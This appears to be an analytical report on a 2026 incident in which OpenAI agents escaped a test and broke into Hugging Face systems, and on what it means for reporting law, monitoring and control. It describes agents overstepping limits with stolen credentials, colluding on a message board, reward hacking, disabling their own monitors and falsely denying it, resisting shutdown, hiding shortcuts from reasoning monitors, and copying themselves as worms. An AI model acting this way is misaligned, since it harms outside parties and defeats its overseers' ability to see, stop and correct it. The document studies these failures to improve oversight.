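| Rule | Was the attack reportable? | To whom, and by when | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Officials say no; arguable on later evidence | Office of Emergency Services, 4 August | Injury or, failing that, deception and the test exemption |
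| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, had it been in force | Department of Financial Services, 23 July | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably for Sol, doubtful for the research model | AI Office, 25 July | Release to the public, and how serious the breach was |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the AI Office.

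The length of the deadline would have mattered more for the earlier warnings. Neither state's definition clearly covers the administrator access to Artifactory that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July. If that access had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face's staff had shut the agents out. A brief notice to a state office would have given somebody outside the company a reason to ask about the tests, though it might not have stopped them.

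### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted its own framework for disclosing cases of misalignment. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents first. OpenAI promised the framework after outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board.

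The framework covers training, evaluation and deployment, including cases that harmed no one. The first six reports vary in severity, and one concerns notes that a model wrote during training, instructing itself not to be subservient. No state would require a company to report those notes unless the case also met the other conditions for deception. The framework therefore applies much earlier than the laws do, when a developer can still correct a model before it affects outsiders.

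But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and nothing in the framework prevents it from keeping one secret. The reports also can't show whether its models are becoming safer. OpenAI itself warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not indicate how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may appear worse than one that does neither.

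OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for disclosures of this kind, and that it hopes to develop one with other developers, researchers and governments. Until then, outsiders can't easily compare its reports with its competitors'. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for critical safety incidents and for reporting them externally. That document may carry more legal weight, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish.

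### Toner on the models that companies keep to themselves

By July, the White House was in effect requiring companies to test their most advanced models before releasing them widely. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) considers such tests sensible but argues that a policy built around release dates has an "enormous blind spot" because it does not cover companies' extensive internal use of unreleased models. A rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July agents.

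Toner compares AI companies to chemical plants and to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where the work itself is dangerous and regulators oversee it as well as the product. As a first step, companies could test their best internal models, perhaps every three months, using the tests they now run before a release. Later, governments could adopt a practice from banking, where teams of "resident examiners" work inside the largest firms.

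State law partly covers companies' internal use of their models. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. New York will require the same. But the companies make these assessments themselves and the summaries are confidential, so the laws give officials little means of discovering a risk that a company has missed. Toner is right that this falls well short of outside oversight.

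Her proposal for regular tests has a drawback. The July attack began in a test of an unreleased model with some of its safeguards off. Governments would learn more about internal models from more tests of that kind, but each one would also give the agents another opportunity to escape. The testing rules therefore need to cover containment as well as scheduling.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had in early December 2026 for regulating the most advanced systems. Each proposal would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

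Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would change the reporting threshold most directly. One published version counts a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under that version, whether OpenAI had to report the July attack would depend largely on what "loss of control" means. The state laws have been able to leave its meaning open because they also require an injury.

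Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. On its own, that requirement has the weakness Toner describes, because it would not apply to a model a company keeps for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further than either. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like Toner's resident examiners, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability rule would move the line close to the strict view that control fails when an agent exceeds its limits, at least where outsiders are affected. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might be able to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines without proving that OpenAI was careless, that anyone was injured or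 that the agents had deceived their developer.

The word "unintended" could be hard to apply in court, because a company that gave its agents vague instructions might dispute what it had intended. That argument would hardly help OpenAI in this case, because the company has never suggested that it wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. But liability would not replace a duty to report, because a victim can claim compensation only after discovering whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face's staff learned this a week after they had contained the attack. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

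## Does the fault lie in the agents or in their surroundings?

A liability rule would give AI companies a strong reason to prevent another attack like the one in July, but they would still have to work out what to change. Critics of OpenAI's engineering, such as Khlaaf, would start with the agents' surroundings: the impossible tasks, the route to the internet and the missing monitors. Scott Alexander, who regards the attack as misalignment, would look harder at the models and what their training rewarded. The same models might be safe in a better-designed setting if the surroundings were to blame, but if the fault lay in the models, a better sandbox will hold them only until they find another gap.

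### What the agents knew

METR found no sign that the agents mistook the attack for part of the test, which would have made it easier to excuse. Each agent had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. METR used AI classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents believed. The agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The sample was small, but some of the statements were explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

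Some agents held back from particular acts. One noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided to stay out of it. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to touch them on ethical grounds, but it went on using stolen credentials. A third found a way to send email and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent. Yet the group was willing to break into a company's servers, so the agents seem to have had scruples about particular acts without applying them to the whole enterprise. METR found that ethical concerns very rarely limited what the agents did.

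A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Others saw no way to report. One that had recognised a serious security breach wrote, "We can notify? No user."

This last reason points to the surroundings, because OpenAI had given the agents nobody to report to. But METR notes that the agents didn't look for a way to report, even when they remarked on the lack of one. They could probably have found someone to contact, since they were able to get out of a sandbox and into another company's systems.

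### Why they joined anyway

Many of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified had more than one reason for joining. Apart from learning about the scorer or finding solutions, their reasons were less specific. Sixty-six were interested in credentials or shared infrastructure generally, 44 were exploring to see what turned up, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

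A few agents risked their own tasks to help. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators recruited agents with little budget left. One recruit hesitated to give up the rest of its run. Another agent told it that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go", and appears to have gone ahead.

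Messages like these were part of the surroundings of any agent reading the board. They supplied information, instructions and a justification, since other agents were already doing the same thing. The readiness to act on them came from the agent. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, but only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board at all. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already looked for a way around their task and found others doing the same, and it is much weaker evidence of how a typical agent would behave.

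### Tasks with no approved solution

Most of the agents on the board were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no model has solved. Bouke calculates that if the agents discussed 100 different tasks, they covered 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) but only 7 of the other 700 (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one of the others, and this ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed.

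The 22% of targets that no model has solved are not necessarily impossible. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Both figures could be right, because an agent can sometimes reach the flag through a different flaw.

The ratio also doesn't prove that impossible tasks made the agents misbehave. Stuck agents have a stronger motive, but they also have more time to find a message board than agents that finish and leave, and the two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed, which in some runs was far more than customers can buy. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest.

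Two other studies suggest that more reasoning doesn't help an agent recognise that it should stop. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist, at four levels of effort. The share of runs in which it correctly left the code alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted 28 tasks that called for initiative, and passed 52% of runs at the default setting but only 27% at high effort. It raised the problem in 5% of its failed runs at the default setting and in none at high effort.

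Giving agents an approved way out seems to work better. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for human review. The result doesn't show whether the model became less inclined to cheat or simply flagged tasks it would otherwise have cheated on, though either would be useful to a designer.

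### What training had rewarded

The agents came to the July test with habits from earlier training. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common during one run that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way to write files into the place where the library was stored, copied the original and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator access to its computer and changed the time directly. Actions like this also earned rewards.

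The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this increase resulted from training with its official collaboration tool.

OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that it runs too many to be sure each can be solved as intended. Developers also sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut, so it can be hard to tell ingenuity from cheating.

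Faults in the agents are therefore harder to separate from faults in their surroundings than they seem. A broken training task is a fault in the surroundings, but a model rewarded in training for working round it may carry the habit into other settings. By July, repairing only the sandbox would have left the habit in place.

### Experiments that vary the conditions

Researchers can better separate the influence of an agent from that of its surroundings in a simulated workplace, where they decide what the agent knows and can do. Ying and colleagues varied three conditions. Goal pressure meant an urgent deadline or something similar. Weakened constraints meant that software had replaced the agent's history with a summary that left out some of the agent's limits. An unsafe opportunity was a forbidden action that would work if the agent tried it. An approved way to proceed was always available.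 Five models each did each of six kinds of work five times under all eight combinations, for 1,200 runs in total.

The rates of loss of control, by the study's own definition, were:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column are almost guaranteed, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist. The important difference is between 9% and 55%. Pressure mattered much less, raising the average rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

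The researchers then tried ten more kinds of work, with pressure, weakened constraints and an unsafe opportunity all present. Agents exceeded their limits in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, agents exceeded them in none of 250 runs. Shortening the history did not cause violations by itself. On four of the kinds of work, agents committed no violations when the summary kept the limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it dropped them. In one case, an agent was allowed to prepare the reversal of a software release but needed the release owner's approval to carry it out. The summary left out the approval requirement, and the agent went ahead with the reversal.

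Much of the fault in these cases lies with the software that wrote the summary, because it left out a limit the operator had set and the agent could no longer see it. But the models' rates ranged from 30% to 92% under identical conditions, so some were better than others at holding back without being reminded.

The July agents kept writing down their limits, so they had not forgotten them. The closest parallel is the 9.33% of runs, 28 in all, in which agents exceeded limits they could see. Ying and colleagues say little about these runs, but their other figures imply that all 28 involved recovering a research artefact. (Agents broke their limits in 78 runs of that task. Only 50 runs of it combined missing limits with an unsafe opportunity, so at least 28 of the 78 had visible limits.) The study labels the danger in this task "path exhaustion", and the forbidden action was to contact an outside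 service, much as in July. With the limits visible, two models did this in all ten of their runs, a third did it in eight, and the other two never did. All five worked in the same surroundings, so the difference in behaviour here came from the models.

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that pressure had mixed effects, but that losing the normal tool had a more consistent effect. They gave seven open-weight models a simulated task with a normal tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. The normal tool either made the agent wait or failed permanently. Permanent failure increased the use of the risky tool in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and scenario and reduced it in none. On the cyber-security task, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when it only had to wait, but it did so in 42 of 102 runs when the normal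 tool failed permanently, each time after seeing the failure.

Three other models often used the risky tool on the same task without trying the normal one first, so the closed route doesn't explain their behaviour. Qi and colleagues conclude that such a rate is a property of a model under a particular condition, and that researchers should report both the model and the condition.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The product of the three scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model failed in simulations designed to tempt it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often. These simulations can't show how often models would fail in ordinary work, but the results are further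 evidence against the idea that any capable model would have behaved in the same way.

### 840 runs without a violation

*Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found no misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, or in its sibling Terra. The agents did routine office work, such as clearing an audit queue. Their goal was to complete 100% of the items, but honest work could complete only 80–90%. In two of the three versions of each task, using a tool that policy reserved for somebody else would have closed the gap. No agent called that tool in any of the 840 runs, half at low effort and half at maximum effort.

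Bouke suggests that this is compatible with the July attack because the test software blocked the forbidden tool, so no violation could have shown up however often the agents tried. But in the study, the tool worked in two of the three versions, and no agent tried to use it in any of them.

The differences in the tasks are a better explanation. The policy explicitly banned the tool and stayed in view, conditions that also produced very low rates of rule-breaking in most of the work that Ying and colleagues tested. Unlike the July agents, an agent that could not complete an item had an approved way to dispose of it. Doing so counted as success, even though the agent missed the 100% target. The runs were also short, limited to 20 or 32 rounds of tool use, and each agent worked alone, so no peers could tell it that everyone else was breaking the rules.

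Higher effort made agents look up the rules more often, but they did not go on to break them. The rise in participation with effort in July was therefore probably due less to longer thinking itself than to long runs with no good way to end.

If all 840 runs were comparable, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.36% even though none occurred, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 36 violations.

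### How the risk builds up during a run

Bouke's competing-hazards model shows how the same agent could look safe in one test and dangerous in another. It treats a run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. At each attempt the run may end in one of four ways, each with its own probability:

- s: the agent completes the task by approved means.
- g: the agent stops safely.
- d: a monitor halts the run.
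- e: the agent escapes its scope.

Otherwise the agent tries again. An escape requires both an out-of-scope attempt, with probability a, and surroundings that let it succeed, with probability b:

e = a × b

Halving either one halves e, which is why a developer can reduce the risk from both directions.

Let h be the total chance that the run ends at any given attempt, so that h = s + g + d + e. Assume for simplicity that none of these chances changes during the run. To escape at attempt number t, the agent must first get through t − 1 attempts without the run ending, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(t − 1). The chance of escaping at exactly that attempt is therefore e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding this up from the first attempt to the last gives a geometric series, whose sum is:

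F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

F(K) is the chance that the agent escapes within its budget. As K grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so with an unlimited budget the risk is e/h, the share of all endings that are escapes.

If an agent makes an out-of-scope attempt 1% of the time, and its surroundings let half of these attempts succeed, then e is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. In this example, no monitor can halt the run, so d is zero. The table shows the risk in three situations with the same a and b.

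| Situation | s | g | h | Risk after 10 attempts | Risk after 100 attempts | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, agent sometimes stops | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 0 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 4.5% | 18.4% | 20% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 100% |

After ten attempts the three situations look much alike, so a short test might not distinguish them. After 100 attempts, the agent that can neither finish nor stop is about ten times as likely to have escaped as the one with a solvable task. It is no more likely to break its limits on any one attempt, but it makes many more attempts. This is close to how OpenAI describes July, when its models worked for a long time on tasks they couldn't solve and rarely gave up.

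In the model, an operator who will accept a 5% risk of escape can allow the agent that never stops only 10 attempts. On the solvable task, no limit on attempts is necessary, because the risk never rises above 4%.

Real hazards change during a run. An agent may become more inclined to try something forbidden as its approved options run out, and each attempt may teach it something about the boundary. Bouke also warns that a and b do not neatly separate the agent's fault from that of its surroundings. How often an agent tries to leave depends partly on what it can see and whether earlier attempts failed, and how often it succeeds depends partly on which attempt it chooses.

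### From one run to a thousand

A developer rarely runs an agent only once. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape, low enough that 100 trial runs would probably show nothing. The chance that a single run stays within its limits is 0.999. If the runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

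1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

That probability is about 63%, and with 10,000 runs it exceeds 99.99%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so even very well-behaved agents might have produced an escape if the boundary had gaps.

However, the July runs were not independent, because they used the same software and their agents could read one another's messages. If all the runs depend on the same gap, they may all escape or none may, and the chance of at least one escape could then be well below 63%. Sharing discoveries, on the other hand, raises that chance. When one agent posted working credentials, it raised b for every agent that read the post. Messages urging others to help probably raised a as well, and may have made agents less willing to stop. Bouke proposes testing the effect of sharing by giving two groups of agents the same total budget and letting only one group share what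 it finds.

### Records that would settle the question

For July, the evidence so far suggests that the surroundings largely explain which agents got into trouble, since most were stuck on tasks that no model has solved. The models themselves are the reason so many agents, once stuck, knowingly went past their limits. Nobody has published the numbers needed to say how much each contributed.

The first is a count of blocked attempts. Reports written after an escape describe the attempt that succeeded but seldom include the number that failed before it. If agents made 200 out-of-scope attempts in 10,000 steps and 10 succeeded, a would be 2% and b would be 5%. An investigator who knew only about the 10 successes could not calculate either a or b.

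Safe stops matter just as much, but METR's transcripts can't supply examples, because OpenAI selected those transcripts by looking for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. An agent that reported on the first day that its task was impossible and then stopped would not be among them. The records should also include failed attempts to stop, which can look like refusals to anyone who sees only the result. Bouke describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a test with a misconfigured command, then tried to give up seven more times.

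Investigators also need to know whether each task was solvable, how many attempts the agent had, and whether it knew its budget. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, 58 don't record safe stops, and none releases everything the model requires.

With those records, a fairly simple experiment could go much further. Researchers would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a working way to refer them to a person. The model would run behind a boundary that blocked and logged every attempt to leave. If the attempts almost disappeared when the agent could refer tasks to a person, better surroundings would be the obvious remedy. If they continued on tasks that the agent could solve honestly, the model would need to change. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could begin this work now, but only OpenAI could do the same for the research model that most of the July agents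 ran on.

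## Could the developers see it, stop it and undo it?

Some agents will exceed their limits again, whichever side is more to blame. By the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the developer still has control if it can see what the agents are doing and can adjust or halt them. It will often need to repair the effects too. A company can be good at one of these and bad at the others, as OpenAI was in July. It could have ended the runs at any time but did not know it needed to.

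### Weeks and months before anyone noticed

Bouke's list of 22 incidents shows a recurring gap between when agents acted and when the public heard about it. The events cluster between April and July 2026, and the disclosures between July and September. The longest gap is 11 months, for an internal test in October 2025. Detection dates are much scarcer than disclosure dates, but a few cases have enough detail to compare. The date for the wiki comes from eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), and the dates in the last row come from ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

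| Incident | What happened when | Developer noticed | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents copy data from Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | 98 days |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | from May | no date known | September | about 4 months |
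| Claude leaves a test run with the firm Irregular | April | in a later review | July | about 3 months |
| OpenAI agent removes its own monitor | by 6 October | 6 October | 20 October | about 2 weeks |

In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 44 to tell the public. Only the first delay shows a failure to see what the agent was doing, because the second depended on what OpenAI chose to publish and what the law required.

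The Hugging Face row looks good only because it starts on 11 July. An agent had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the problem in late May, but for much of those 55 days the people in charge didn't know about it.

Outsiders sometimes noticed the agents before the developers did. Hugging Face's staff had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert, and the wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages while the agents were still posting. An attack on an organisation with less attentive staff might have lasted longer.

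A table like this will almost always make recent incidents look better, which weakens the October case as a sign that OpenAI has become faster. An incident from October can appear in the table by December only if somebody found it within two months. If another agent removed its monitor in the same week and nobody has noticed, that case will show up later, with a longer delay, or never. Bouke makes the related point that an agent which successfully hides its actions leaves fewer recorded attempts, so it looks safer in the records than a clumsy one.

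### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

OpenAI has responded to the delays mainly by having software read what its models write before they act. It now requires this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its newer Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI also describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action instead of each step separately. This should help with long tasks, in which each step can look harmless while the agent moves slowly towards a limit.

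OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the July breach. But during the investigation, it improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the monitor behind the estimate includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case it had already studied. A fairer test would use an incident that the developers hadn't seen when they built the monitor.

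Monitors of this kind also depend on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can easily make that record less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

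The drop in suspicious words could mislead anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary into thinking that it was cheating much less. For a rough estimate, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. It would have taken about 11 silently and 89 openly at first, and about 46 silently and 80 openly by the end. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth.

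In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that set the rewards, and the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from one small pair of runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that follows this policy has to tolerate unpleasant things in the reasoning, because training them away would leave it unable to see them.

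Some models may also be able to control what they write without such an accident. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

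July was an unusually favourable case for this method, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and no monitor was reading it. Developers can't count on future agents to be so open, so they will need to compare an agent's written reasoning with independent records of what it did, such as network logs that it can't alter.

### How fast people could stop a run

The agents did not prevent OpenAI's staff from stopping the July runs once the staff had decided to do so, and the delay came before that decision. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

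On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, so the new rule would have required a pause by 12:33. OpenAI didn't begin stopping runs until 17:37, and in the meantime agents took administrator control of a research cluster. The rule might have made an even bigger difference on 27 June, if somebody had classed that day's alert as severe. The staff on call knew the alert was genuine but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they could have continued only if it was a false alarm.

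OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic in severe cases. That would remove the delay, but an automatic system can act only on alerts it receives.

### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two agents that had interfered with such alerts during ordinary internal coding work. One ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the other on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

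On 3 October, the Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated this as a reason to turn off the alerts. While moving a program to a new system, the Astra agent removed the program's monitor so that the code would match a reference version, then told the user it had not.

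ABC News reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI found several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring switched off.

OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents went too far in trying to carry out their instructions, but it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. It has not ruled out that the models tend to evade monitoring, and is developing tests to find out. Over-persistence does not easily explain the false denial, since nothing in the task required it. But the denial does not prove that the agents were trying to hide what they did, because agents often misreport their own work. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

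One way to separate the explanations would be to give agents many similar coding tasks in which the instructions, read literally, call for removing a component. In half the tasks, the component would be a safety monitor. In the other half, it would be an equally important component unrelated to oversight, such as a backup. If agents removed both equally often, the problem would be that they read instructions carelessly. If they removed the monitor more often, or lied more often about removing it, OpenAI would have a much worse problem.

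OpenAI doesn't need to know which motive the agents had before changing its systems. These agents could switch off their own monitoring because it was part of the code or settings they were allowed to edit. A monitor they couldn't access would have kept running in either case. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable, which seems the right priority.

### Shutdown experiments since 2025

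An older set of experiments led to the same argument about eagerness and evasion. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some of OpenAI's models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems, in some runs despite being instructed to allow it. Bouke, who includes the experiment among the 22 incidents, notes that the task was feasible and that the effects stayed inside the sandbox.

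Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions conflicted, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then ran many more trials with newer models and clearer wording. It found that the wording mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

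The criticism weakens the claim that these models wanted to survive, but it is less reassuring about whether people can stop them. An experimenter who knows that two instructions conflict can rewrite them. However, whoever told the Sol agent to send no messages during a search could hardly have foreseen that it would apply that instruction to security alerts. Any of the thousands of instructions that operators give agents might conflict with a safeguard in a way nobody has thought of.

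Newer models don't all behave the same way. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to tempt it, though it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. OpenAI's October cases arose in ordinary work rather than in such tests, so good test results may not show how a model will behave in ordinary work.

### Switching off the model does not undo its work

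OpenAI stopped all use of the main July model on 25 July and quarantined its weights. This stopped the agents running on that model at OpenAI, but almost everything they had already done remained, and each part needed a different remedy.

Stolen credentials are the most manageable part, since the owner can cancel them. But the owner must know which ones were stolen, and the agents had taken Hugging Face's credentials from machines in four regions. At OpenAI, agents could create new administrator credentials because they had obtained the key Artifactory used to sign them. A company in that position has to replace the signing key as well as cancel the credentials.

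Copied data is worse because it can't be taken back. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol put some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can delete a dataset from its own site but can't recover copies that people have already downloaded.

The notes, accounts and tools that agents leave behind can also outlast the model that made them. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found what earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of Artifactory. If OpenAI had switched off the first model a week earlier but left this material in place, the later agents could still have used it.

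The developers' hardest task is to establish that no copy of the model or its programs is still running. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, asks why agents that had set up "a self-respawning fleet" across Hugging Face's machines could not have done the same at OpenAI. Nobody has produced evidence that they did. Rebuilding a compromised cluster from scratch, as OpenAI did, is a sensible response to this doubt because it removes hidden programs without anyone having to find them, though only from the machines the owner thinks to rebuild.

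### Can a model copy itself and keep running?

Until recently there was little good evidence on self-copying. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-copying "speculative", their weakest category, because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities, they add, responsible researchers may never be able to show this, since a fully realistic test of self-copying would mean letting a model loose.

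Models have improved quickly since then. In Palisade's newer experiments, agents had to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from about 5% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6. Models with downloadable weights copied themselves, but Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen instead. The agents were instructed to replicate, so the experiment doesn't show that they would choose to.

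Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that a large model's files can total hundreds of gigabytes, which would be hard to move across a monitored network unnoticed.

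Small models would avoid that obstacle. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic published in October. To see whether cheap hardware could run a useful model, its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly.

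In a separate experiment, the researchers built a simulated network of eight computers and put an AI "worm", a program that spreads by copying itself, on one of them. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps. When these models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Anthropic expected a small model to catch up with GLM-5.2 before the end of the year, based on how fast small models had been improving.

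Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, thinks Anthropic "engineered" the experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the models, the models had explicit orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Kurtzer is right that this does not show a worm spreading through protected devices. But many household devices are poorly secured, and the experiment shows that finding, copying and installing a model no longer needs a person at each step.

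Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, assuming the worm kept finding new targets. To make the number shrink, people would have to clean up more than a fifth of the infected devices every day. That would be hard with televisions and ovens whose owners may not know anything is wrong. Anthropic says in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that such a worm "would be challenging to shut down", and UK AISI warns that self-replication may be especially difficult to reverse.

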